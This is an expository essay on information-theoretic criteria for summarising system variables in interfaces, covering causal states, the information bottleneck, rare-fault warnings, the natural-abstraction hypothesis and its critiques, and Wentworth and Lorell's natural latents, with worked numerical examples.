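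They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When Z depends only on the present value of X, either one also implies computational closure. Computational closure doesn't always imply them, because merging states tidily may still discard detail that would have improved the forecast. They add that causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only when X includes everything relevant; otherwise, the states are a best guess.

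One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, we pick one of n molecules at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. The detailed state records which chamber each molecule is in, and the coarse state, Z, counts the molecules in the first chamber. With 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion detailed states but only 41 counts. Suppose the count is 30 and q is 1/2. The count falls by one with probability (1/2)(30/40) = 0.375, rises by one with probability (1/2)(10/40) = 0.125, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on which 30 molecules are in the first chamber, so all three kinds of closure hold.

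Now suppose that 20 of the molecules are heavy and, when picked, move with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. When the first chamber holds 30 molecules, the count falls with probability 0.31 if 10 of them are heavy and 0.25 if 20 are. After this small change, the count no longer predicts its own future as well as the full detail does, so the designer has to show separate counts of heavy and light molecules.

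Rosas and colleagues find closure in a simple neural network too. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its neurons and tends to settle into whichever pattern its activity most resembles. The input to each neuron depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern. So a handful of similarity scores can replace the states of all the neurons, at least for predicting future scores.

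A closed description may not be worth showing. If one component of a system is pure noise, like a series of coin tosses, its past predicts its future exactly as well as the full detail does, because neither predicts it at all. Rosas and colleagues detect this case by counting causal states, since pure noise has only one. They also acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, which may have an enormous number of causal states to estimate. *Emergence* (2025), a review across several sciences, questions how closure relates to emergence in the sense of novelty. That doubt matters less for an interface, because its user needs a description that predicts well, whether or not it counts as emergent.

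### Naming the target

The screening-off rule refers to "salient" behaviour, and every construction in this section needs someone to specify which behaviour is salient. Tishby and colleagues argue that finding a relevant summary is not a well-posed problem until someone defines relevance. In their example, a good summary of a speech recording keeps the words and can discard the voice if the target is the transcript, but it has to keep the voice if the target is the speaker's identity.

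Similarly, the tank's operator needs the net inflow and the accountant needs the total outflow, so a display for both people must show both figures. "The smallest summary of the tank" therefore has no meaning until we know who will use it and for what.

A designer can avoid choosing which part of the future to predict by using causal states, which take the whole future as their target. But Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that causal states are optimal for "the hardest job", predicting futures of every length. Two pasts that lead to the same predictions for the next hour but different ones for next year belong to different causal states, so a user who cares only about the next hour has to read a distinction they don't need. The designer also still has to choose what to measure, because *What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as giving optimal predictions of "our observables".

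### A fault too rare to count

Even a well-chosen target can leave out what matters most if the designer measures the loss in bits. Suppose that a fault destroys a plant in one run in 10,000, and that a warning light comes on before every such fault and at no other time. The entropy of the light is

H = −0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.00133 + 0.00014 ≈ 0.0015 bits.

The warning light comes on in only one run in 10,000, so its entropy is well below 0.01 bits, and it can't supply more information than that entropy. A designer who allows the display to omit up to 0.01 bits about the target can therefore remove the light and still pass the test. The same is true of a perfect warning of any fault rarer than about one in 1,200. When the light does come on, the operator gains log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits. But mutual information is an average over all runs, and in the other 9,999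 the operator learns almost nothing from the light.

The bottleneck objective handles this light better than a fixed tolerance does. The light takes up 0.0015 bits of memory and provides the same number of bits about the fault, so it is worth keeping at any β above 1. Real warnings are rarely so precise. Suppose the light comes on in one run in 100, including every run with a fault, so that 99 out of 100 warnings are false. It now takes up about 0.081 bits and provides about 0.00067 bits about the fault, so the objective favours keeping it only if β exceeds about 121. Yet an operator would want to see it, because the chance of disaster when the light is on is one in 100, a hundred times the base rate.

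### Three ways to keep the warning

An obvious remedy is to weight errors by their cost. Suppose the fault costs 10 million dollars and stopping a run early costs 10,000. Without the light, the best policy is to keep running, at an expected cost of 1,000 dollars a run. With the imprecise light, the operator stops whenever it comes on, at an expected cost of 100 dollars a run. The light saves 900 dollars a run, so a designer who measures its value in money instead of bits will keep it.

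The result depends heavily on the estimate of the damage. If the designer had estimated the damage at 1 million dollars, the operator would gain nothing by responding to the light, because a warning would then mean an expected loss of 10,000 dollars, exactly the cost of stopping. Tishby and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. In the older theory they build on, an engineer first chooses a function that scores each kind of error, and they observe that an arbitrary choice of function amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. Weighting puts the judgement about what matters into the weights, where a reviewer can at least see and dispute it.

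The designer could instead make the fault a separate target. This does nothing if the tolerance stays at 0.01 bits, because the target contains only 0.0015 bits in total. The designer has to require the summary to keep a proportion of the available information about the fault, such as 95 per cent, or set a direct limit on missed faults and false alarms. Testing such a limit takes a lot of data, because there is about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no fault in 10,000 ordinary runs. Testers will usually have to produce faults deliberately or simulate them. The method also protects only against faults that somebody has thought to list, and a programmer who had never heard of row hammer would not have listed it.

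Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward over time, offers another approach. A state abstraction merges states of the environment so that the agent has fewer to deal with. Let Q(s,a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A value-preserving abstraction merges two states only if Q is the same in both for every action. Stopping costs 10,000 dollars whether the imprecise light is on or off, but running costs an expected 100,000 dollars when it is on and nothing when it is off. The value of running differs, so the two states stay separate. This comparison doesn't depend on how often the light comes on, which is an advantage over counting bits.

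A summary that preserves expected value can still hide the risk of a disaster. Suppose running the plant is certain to cost 1,000 dollars in one state and has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 10 million dollars in another. The expected costs are equal, and stopping costs the same in both states, so a value-preserving abstraction merges them. The operator then can't tell a routine expense from a small risk of losing the plant. A stricter condition, bisimulation, merges two states only if every action gives the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. It keeps these two states separate if the wrecked plant is a state of its own, but it requires a larger summary. Designers who relax either condition to save space should limit the worst error in any state, because a limit on the average error would again let the summary omit rare states.

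In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) connect bisimulation with causal states. They study simulated worlds for testing AI agents, and ask how much a designer can leave out without the agent being able to tell. An outcome in their framework can combine a reward with an observation, so the simulation has to reproduce both. They show that every model whose state an agent could calculate in real time reduces, by bisimulation, to one standard model, which is the counterpart of the causal states for a system that responds to actions. Models can be smaller still if the designer allows "quasi-probabilities", which follow most of the rules of probability but can be negative. These models use less memory but are harder to interpret, because a person can't read a negative number as the chance that the world is in some state.

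## What does the natural-abstraction hypothesis claim?

The tank's operator and the accountant need different summaries because they have different targets. The natural-abstraction hypothesis implies that a designer should rarely need entirely new variables for a new user's target, because most of a system's distant effects depend on the same few quantities and most minds learn to track them.

In his original statement of the hypothesis, quoted on the LessWrong reference page *Natural Abstraction*, John Wentworth claims that for most systems, the information relevant "far away" has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also claims that these short summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner illustrate the idea with a mouse running from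 a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair. A dog watching the same cat would need much the same information.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims, which he calls abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility, and suggests an experiment for each. Chan, Lang and Jenner split it into nine claims.

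Abstractability means that a few numbers can summarise most systems. To test it, a researcher could simulate a realistic system in detail and count how many numbers about one part are needed to predict distant parts. *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* describes a small version with two clusters of about 1,000 points each. If the clusters are far apart, the three coordinates of one cluster's centre of mass should be enough to describe its effect on the other, but if they overlap, there may be no short summary. The researcher therefore places them a moderate distance apart, calculates how each small movement in one cluster changes its effect on the other, and counts the independent directions of movement that make a noticeable difference. A count close to 3,000, the number of coordinates in a cluster, would be evidence against abstractability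 in that system.

Convergence means that many kinds of mind learn the same summaries. It is harder to say what would refute this claim. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's version, minds need only draw their concepts from a common pool, so someone who has never seen snow and lacks the concept is not a counterexample. It is also unclear which minds the claim covers. Wentworth suggested at the time that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". One critic asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, if not existing systems that use different abstractions. The hypothesis would clearly fail if two capable systems had seen the same environment and predicted it equally well, but could not learn each other's variables.

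Human-compatibility means that the summaries are the ones people use. This claim would fail if a researcher computed the information that matters at a distance in a simulated world and got quantities that predict well but match no human concept. Convergence could still hold in that case, because every AI system might settle on the same variables even though no person would recognise them.

Chan, Lang and Jenner add that the common pool is roughly discrete, which matters for designing an interface. Consider a spinning gear with rotational speed ω and temperature T. One mind might track ω and T, while another tracks ω^α × T^β for arbitrary powers α and β. If minds could settle anywhere in that continuous family, they would all use the same underlying information and still have no concepts in common.

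### What survives in a box of gas

A sealed box of gas is the standard example of information at a distance. A litre of helium at ordinary temperature and pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. Each atom has three coordinates and three components of velocity, so a full description takes about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. Collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty in these numbers, and nearly all of them become useless for prediction. Wentworth's 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem* lists what stays relevant in the long run: the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which are all constant.

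These quantities are enough to predict the pressure on the walls. For a gas of single atoms, the pressure is two-thirds of the energy of motion divided by the volume. If the litre of helium has 152 joules of this energy, its pressure is (2/3) × 152/0.001 ≈ 101,000 pascals, or about one atmosphere. Knowing the speeds of individual atoms would barely improve this prediction.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, uses a gas to explain why very different minds might converge on the same concepts. Someone who knows the gas's average energy per particle can give the probability of each velocity a particular particle might have a long time from now. Without knowing the starting conditions precisely enough to simulate the whole history, a far more intelligent predictor can do no better, so it also has to use energy or something equivalent. Soares shares the hope that "tree" and "window" resemble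 energy in this respect, though they are much messier.

### The telephone theorem

The theorem takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message consists of two independent items, each equally likely to be yes or no. Every player repeats the first item perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after n whispers. The table shows how many bits of information Mₙ carries about M₀.

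| Whispers | First item | Second item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.320 | 1.320 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.079 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 |

Wentworth shows that something similar happens in any such chain. Each version depends only on the one before, so a whisper can't add information about the original, and I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises. It can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Close to that limit, each further whisper loses almost no information about the original. The later players therefore pass on any lasting information almost perfectly.

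He then asks what could carry information perfectly. Let fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ), the best forecast of the original from the nth version. If a whisper loses no information about M₀, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ each screen off the other from M₀. The forecast from both together equals the forecast from either alone, so fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. The forecast therefore has the same value in both versions and carries all their information about M₀. In the table's example, the forecast gradually comes to depend only on the first item.

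The players can also be layers of a physical system. If someone measures a toaster's temperature from across the room, the layers of air in between form nested Markov blankets, and each layer passes a "message" to the next. For the gas, the layers are snapshots at successive times, and the conserved quantities carry information from each snapshot to the next.

The quantity may be exact only in the limit. Wentworth gives the example of cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first, with a random error of standard deviation σ in each, then cutting two more to match each of those, and so on. No layer of strings determines anything exactly about the next, but the average length changes less and less between layers because more errors cancel out. After n rounds, the strings together give as much information about the original length as one measurement with an error of σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ).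 This error never exceeds σ, so some of the information survives any number of rounds.

In an appendix to *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner warn against reading too much into the theorem, because it puts no limit on the size of the forecast fₙ. If every player repeated a thousand-page message perfectly, the theorem would still hold, and the "summary" would be the whole message. One reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to saying that a forecast keeps everything relevant to the forecast and that a finite stock of information can't keep shrinking by large amounts. That seems a fair description of the proof, but the theorem still narrows a designer's search to conserved and nearly conserved quantities, the only candidates for very long forecasts.

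### Redundant information

The telephone theorem requires somebody to choose the chain, and a different chain may give a different summary. Wentworth later proposed a definition that needs only the variables and their joint probabilities. It starts from the observation that useful abstractions tend to appear in many places at once. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear is turning, but not to recover the motion of a single distant atom.

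To measure this redundancy, we pick one variable and replace its value with a new one drawn from its probabilities given all the others. We then repeat this with other variables, one at a time, for a long time. Redundant information is the information that the final values still carry about the original ones, measured by the mutual information I(X⁰;X^∞). If a plant stores the same reading in two columns, each redraw copies the value back from the other column, so the information is never lost.

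The valve example shows a difficulty with this definition. Two independent readings of the valve agree with probability 0.82, so each redraw has an 18 per cent chance of differing from the other reading. After ten or so alternate redraws, almost nothing remains of the original values. With a hundred readings, the other 99 nearly always reveal the valve's state, and the majority would take something like 10²³ redraws to switch from "open" to "shut". Because it would still switch eventually, the redundant information is exactly zero for any finite number of readings and jumps to one bit when the number is infinite.

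Wentworth argued that the redundant information determines every summary from the telephone theorem, as well as the smallest variable that makes all the parts independent of one another. Chan, Lang and Jenner found these arguments plausible but could not turn them into full proofs. The definition is also unhelpful when a system stores every variable exactly twice, because all its information is then redundant, including details that nobody needs.

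### When a summary stays small

We also have to write down an interface's summaries, which can be difficult even when they exist. Suppose we divide a chair into 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states. A table of probabilities for every combination would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. In *Background*, a post about testing the hypothesis, Wentworth says that computing natural abstractions exactly is #P-hard in general, so it belongs with counting problems that are probably even harder than the better-known NP-hard ones. He first tried approximating systems as linear with bell-shaped noise, but this did not work out.

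His next idea came from a classical result in statistics, the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Suppose we want to estimate an unknown parameter θ from n independent measurements. Some distributions have the "exponential family" form

P(x|θ) = h(x) × exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ),

where g(x) is a fixed list of features of one measurement, f(θ) gives their weights, h(x) doesn't depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of n measurements adds up their exponents, so the data affect the estimate of θ only through the total of g(x) over all the measurements. For a normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²). Two numbers, the sum and the sum of squares, can therefore replace a million measurements without losing any information about the mean or the variance.

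The theorem is the converse, that under certain technical conditions only exponential families have a sufficient summary that stays the same size as the data grow. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) traces the first work on this connection to Pitman and Koopman, who assumed that the probabilities vary smoothly. The Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails, has no such summary, so an analyst has to keep every measurement.

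Wentworth generalised the theorem to variables that aren't independent, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others, and Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a full proof. If a summary much smaller than the system keeps all the system's information about θ, then all but a few of the interactions must have the exponential form. If distant influences always met this condition, an interpreter could represent an abstraction as a list of features and weights instead of an enormous table.

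But the theorem assumes that a small summary exists, which is the part that most needs explaining. Soares argued to Wentworth that even if the information that makes distant parts of a system independent is small, there might be no small way to summarise what a local observation reveals about it. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" he had not paid enough attention to. He had also hoped to show that redundant information always leads to exponential families, but the proof turned out to be wrong, and by 2023 he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the whole statement was false.

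### A spectrum with one large value

None of these results shows that real summaries are small, so the evidence for that has to come from measurement. One method is to tabulate the covariance between every variable in one part of a system and every variable in a distant part. A singular value decomposition of the table then finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each part, that vary together most strongly, then the next strongest pair, and so on. Each singular value measures how strongly the two sums in its pair vary together.

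Slides for a talk by Wentworth, also titled *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list the leading singular values of a covariance matrix as 598,000, 121, 0.191, 0.00103 and 0.000201. The first is almost 5,000 times the second and makes up 99.98 per cent of their sum. If these values came from two distant parts of a machine, a designer could capture nearly all the covariance between those parts by showing one number, or at most two.

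This isn't quite the same as capturing nearly all the information, because covariance detects only linear relationships and its size depends on the units. Two quantities can also be perfectly related and still have a tiny covariance. For example, the perfect warning light for the one-in-10,000 fault has a covariance of only about 0.0001 with it, which is half the smallest value on Wentworth's list.

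### Discovering variables instead of inventing them

If the hypothesis is true, an interpreter could find the variables worth exposing rather than invent them. A theory of abstraction would describe the mathematical form these variables take in the world, and the interpreter could search a network for structures with that form. Jenner suggests that a few examples would then be enough to identify each structure, much as a person who sees snow for the first time learns the concept from very few cases. This wouldn't work for an arbitrary neuron, since the examples that activate it may fit many different concepts. Human-compatibility would make it more likely that users could understand what the search found.

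Wentworth thinks that interpretability researchers have neglected their main job, which is to match structures inside a network with structures in the environment. In his view, a readable account of the network's computations doesn't do that. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that such an account helps with the matching, because we usually understand a network's inputs, and learning how it transforms them lets us test guesses about what its internal variables mean. Wentworth answered that a neural network is already a complete description of its own computations, so if such a description and an understanding of the inputs were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He allowed that the approach works for small circuits such as edge detectors. Jenner agreed that it breaks down quickly as circuits grow.

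The designer would still have to ask what the user wants to predict. Whether a sensor has stuck may be recorded in only one place, so a search for redundant information would miss it, even though it matters a great deal to the valve's operator.

### The critiques of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique in March 2023, and Soares published his own review less than two weeks later. All four thought the project was worth pursuing but believed Wentworth had claimed too much for his mathematics. Soares wrote that the technical results were suggestive at best and didn't support the plain-English claims attached to them.

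Wentworth wrote that the existence of low-dimensional summaries was "now basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet addressed their dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that low dimension was the whole claim. They added that no theorem showed that different minds converge or that natural abstractions are discrete. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. He had assumed, based on his intuitions from physics, that there would be few conserved quantities, but now thought this might not be true in general.

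The results also concerned infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out its effects before they reach another galaxy. Most useful concepts are like this, so a theory that covers only information surviving at infinite distance would leave them out. Soares made the same criticism of a theorem on redundant information, which he found to hold only for infinitely many variables. He had hoped to use it to learn about windows, but there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth accepted the criticism and admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases.

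One objection to Wentworth's definitions is that they depend on how we divide a system into variables. Suppose the midpoint between two particles is at −10 or +10, and the first particle is one unit to the right or left of it, with all four cases equally likely. Their positions are then (11, 9), (9, 11), (−9, −11) or (−11, −9). Either position determines the other, so both bits of information are redundant. If we instead describe the system by its midpoint and the first particle's offset, the two numbers are independent and nothing is redundant. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world into neighbouring patches, and that no evolving agent would receive a scrambled mixture of distant patches. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists routinely use centres of mass and distances as variables. Wentworth's reply seems stronger for a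 camera image or a factory floor than for the inside of a neural network, where there may be no obvious equivalent of a patch.

The critics also wanted experiments. Wentworth had always described the hypothesis as mainly empirical, but almost two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major test. He and a colleague had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, and this "basically did not work". A similar attempt on a network that generates images "worked quite well", but he published neither. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* proposes a test on images of handwritten digits. An analyst would redraw an image one pixel at a time, thousands of times, and see what remained. If the definition is right, the result should still be the same digit in roughly the same style. Wentworth liked the idea,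 but said that the details he was still working out made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

They also disagreed about method. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted precise statements because a single counterexample can refute them, while a critic of a vague claim has to refute every possible reading. Wentworth thought that formalising too early would only make the wrong definitions look rigorous. Both sides had a point, though the errors found in his proof sketches support the critics' view.

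Later work has addressed some of these objections. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions for translating one agent's variable into another's and prove that these conditions still work when met only approximately, which answers much of the objection about infinite limits. Chan, Lang and Jenner had also asked whether abstractions come in separate levels or blend smoothly into one another as distance grows. *Introduction*, a post on jointly Gaussian variables, predicts that shared concepts lose their components one at a time, in sudden steps. It also says that this is an easy toy case and that the real world isn't even approximately Gaussian. Other researchers have since run many experiments on whether separately trained networks converge, but their results need separate assessment.

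The complaint about encoding remains. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another in principle, regardless of how hard that information is to extract. For example, if a cipher f scrambles a message X reversibly, but undoing it would take longer than the age of the universe, then f(X) contains all the information in X but is useless to anyone trying to read it. Two networks could likewise contain the same natural abstraction in forms that nobody could match up. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that he had already made this problem his main focus. A later reviewer of the critique added that the theory needs to account for learning, since a concept that takes too much data or computation to learn won't be common to many minds, however much information it preserves.

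## When is one model's variable guaranteed to exist in another?

An interpreter needs to know whether a network contains a variable before asking how the network encodes it. Matching predictions can't establish this, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have very different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* gives conditions under which a variable in one model must also be present in the other.

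They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂. These could be a plant's morning and afternoon logs. Each agent uses latent variables to explain why the logs are related, and Alice's may be very different from Bob's. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of his, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers. All she knows about Bob's latent is that it explains the whole relationship between the logs. If Alice is a designer and Bob is a trained network, the guarantee means that the network's latents are enough to compute the variable she wants to expose.

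The paper uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

- Mediation holds if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ. The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that the observables still share.
- Redundancy holds if each observable alone determines Λ. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the doubt about Λ that remains for someone who has seen only one observable.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Either region alone is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region from the molecules in the other.

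### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The rest of the paper depends on one theorem. If M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and we can calculate R from each of them on its own, then M determines R.

When we fix M at some value, X₁ and X₂ become independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate R from either one alone, so R must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, because any other quantity carries information about its own value. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M.

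The argument still works when the conditions hold only approximately. We can split the uncertainty about R that remains once we know M:

H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁).

The last term is at most H(R|X₁), since knowing M as well can't add uncertainty. The other term is what X₁ would tell us about R, which can't exceed what it would tell us about R and X₂ together. That is I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(X₁;R|M,X₂), and the second part of it is at most H(R|X₂). So

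H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the uncertainty is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

M and R can belong to different agents. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader applied this to a person and an AI system that agree in their predictions of some future observables. If the AI's latent mediates between those observables, and the person cares about something redundant in them, the AI could gather evidence about the future and the person could in principle learn that thing from the AI's latent without seeing the observables. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, and the theorem doesn't help with those.

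### Why no other latent will do

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines every redundant variable, so a natural latent contains the least information of any mediator and the most of any redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, which makes them the same variable under different labels. When the conditions hold approximately, each leaves only a little uncertainty about the other.

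The qualification "under different labels" matters for an interface because a designer can't use the theorem, or screening off, to determine which of several equivalent versions of a variable a person would find easiest to read.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents give Alice her guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

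This is a worst-case argument. A network could store the whole morning log as its only explanation of the afternoon, but designers would rarely want one that does. Even if Alice's latent is not natural, it might be a function of the latents in every network people actually train. But without redundancy, she would have to check each network separately.

### Two thousand coin flips

The paper works through one example numerically. Carol has a coin whose bias, its probability of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The variable to recover is the median of the first batch.

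The first batch determines its own median, so one redundancy error is zero. The second batch usually has the same median, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

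With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately, as in the inequality above, lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits, so even the looser bound is only about three times too high here.

Carol's median isn't a natural latent. Even if we know that the first batch had more heads than tails, we would expect a very different second batch if the first had 900 heads than if it had 510. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of those remain once we know the median. The bias explains the whole relationship, but it has endless decimal places, and we can learn only the first one or two from a thousand flips.

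### The valve again

In the earlier example, the valve's state, S, is a mediator between the two readings because their errors are independent. But each reading is wrong one time in ten, so a single reading leaves H(S|A) ≈ 0.469 bits of uncertainty about S. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about S to 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because S has only one bit of entropy. A model that used reading A as its latent would predict B as well as is possible from A, but none of its variables would determine whether the valve is open.

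Now suppose the sensor reads the valve nine times in the morning and nine times in the afternoon, again with independent errors. Let X₁ be the whole morning batch and X₂ the whole afternoon batch. The majority reading is wrong in about one batch in 1,100. The average uncertainty about S after seeing one batch is 0.0046 bits, and most of it comes from batches that split five to four. These occur about once in 120 batches and leave the same 0.469 bits of uncertainty as a single reading.

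The bound is now 2 × 0.0046, or about 0.009 bits. Any model that gives the right probabilities for the 18 readings, and whose latents fully explain how the morning readings are related to the afternoon ones, must therefore contain the valve's state almost exactly. Only the records have changed, since the valve works as before. A designer can therefore sometimes make a variable recognisable in other people's models by measuring it more often.

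How the readings are grouped also matters. If we treated the 18 readings as 18 separate observables, each one alone would have to determine S, and the redundancy error would again be 0.469 bits. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. Their error bounds get worse as the number of observables increases, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another.

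### What redundancy adds to a Markov blanket, and what it excludes

A Markov blanket between two parts of a system is also a mediator, but its definition doesn't guarantee that another model contains it. The blanket can include a great deal of information that is available from only one of the parts. Requiring redundancy excludes this information. It also resolves the ambiguity between the plant's two identical columns, each of which was a Markov boundary for the later reading. If we take the columns as the two observables, their shared value is the only natural latent, apart from relabelling.

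Natural latents also don't have to come from a list of existing variables. If one observable is the tank's 2,880 recorded flows and the other is an exact gauge reading at midnight, the net inflow is a natural latent between them. We can calculate it from either one, and once we know it, the flows provide no further information about the gauge reading.

The drawback of requiring redundancy is that it excludes variables that change the odds of an event without leaving a trace in the outcome. For example, the imprecise warning light comes on in one run in 100, including every run with a fault. If the two observables are the light and the outcome of the run, the outcome leaves about 0.080 of the light's 0.081 bits of entropy unresolved, because most runs in which the light comes on end normally, and nothing about a normal ending reveals that the light was on. A blank display has no redundancy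 error, and its mediation error is only 0.00067 bits. By these measures it is a much better natural latent than the light, even though the operator would certainly prefer the light.

For the same reason, causal states are a natural latent between a process's past and future only if the future eventually reveals them, as it does in the Even Process.

Redundancy, unlike screening off, therefore ensures that the user's variable can be found in someone else's model. A designer who has to choose between the two properties for a safety display should keep the variable that improves the prediction, even though it will take work to explain.

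### When no natural latent exists

Some pairs of observables have no good natural latent. According to *Natural Latents*, a perfect one exists exactly when two conditions hold. Redundancy requires that some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. In a table of their joint probabilities, this means the rows and columns can be sorted into separate blocks, with zeros everywhere outside the blocks and X₁ and X₂ independent within each block. The natural latent is the variable that identifies which block the pair falls in.

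A little noise destroys this pattern. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a post from June 2026, explains why by comparing two older measures of what two variables have in common. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the largest quantity that two observers can each calculate with certainty from their own observation. Aaron Wyner measured the least information that a latent must carry to explain the whole relationship. Mutual information lies between these measures, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

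For the valve with one reading on each side, they are far apart:

| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| What both readings reveal with certainty | 0 |
| Mutual information between the readings | 0.320 |
| Least information in a full explanation | 0.742 |

The first figure is zero because every combination of readings is possible, so no function of A except a constant always matches a function of B. The last figure is the information that the valve's state carries about the two readings together. Even a very small amount of noise makes the first figure zero. If Y copies a fair coin toss X, except that one time in 100 a fresh toss replaces the copy, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the information that both observers can extract with certainty falls from 1 bit to 0.

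In practice, then, natural latents are nearly always approximate, and the useful question is how small the errors can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026 and the same series, answers it for pairs of quantities with a joint normal distribution. It uses a more lenient redundancy error, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which is the information about the latent that the second observable adds to the first. The two errors of this kind satisfy a simple identity for any distribution:

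I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

For the valve, the right-hand side is 0.742 − 0.320 + 0 = 0.422 bits, or 0.211 on each side. The user of an interface lost the same 0.211 bits when the designer exposed A and hid S.

Two thermometers whose readings have a correlation of 0.9 share about 1.20 bits of information. A latent that explains all of it must have a redundancy error of about 0.46 bits for at least one thermometer. If the designer accepts some mediation error, the best compromise makes all the errors about 0.18 bits. Better thermometers don't remove the problem. As the correlation approaches 1, the minimum redundancy error for a full explanation rises towards half a bit, and the errors in the best compromise rise towards about 0.21 bits. Both fall to zero only when the two readings are identical.

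The half-bit also appears in a standard example of a natural latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from July 2024, considers two runs of 1,000 rolls of the same biased die and treats the bias as natural because either run gives a good estimate of it. A second run of the same length halves the variance of that estimate, which adds half a bit of information about each number that describes the bias, regardless of the runs' length. A coin's bias is a single number, so the error in each direction stays near half a bit. The information that the two runs share keeps growing with their length, so the error shrinks relative to it. An error of half a bit is serious when the observables share one bit and much less so when they share twenty, so it is misleading to quote the error of a natural latent without the shared information.

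The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two observables. A different division may have a different natural latent or none, so the earlier dispute about particles and centres of mass applies here too. Alice and Bob don't need to agree about everything else, and each may have observations that the other lacks.

### Agents who almost agree

The theorem's error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for imperfect agreement about the observables, and two real models never agree perfectly. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that the guarantee can fail badly even when the models disagree only slightly.

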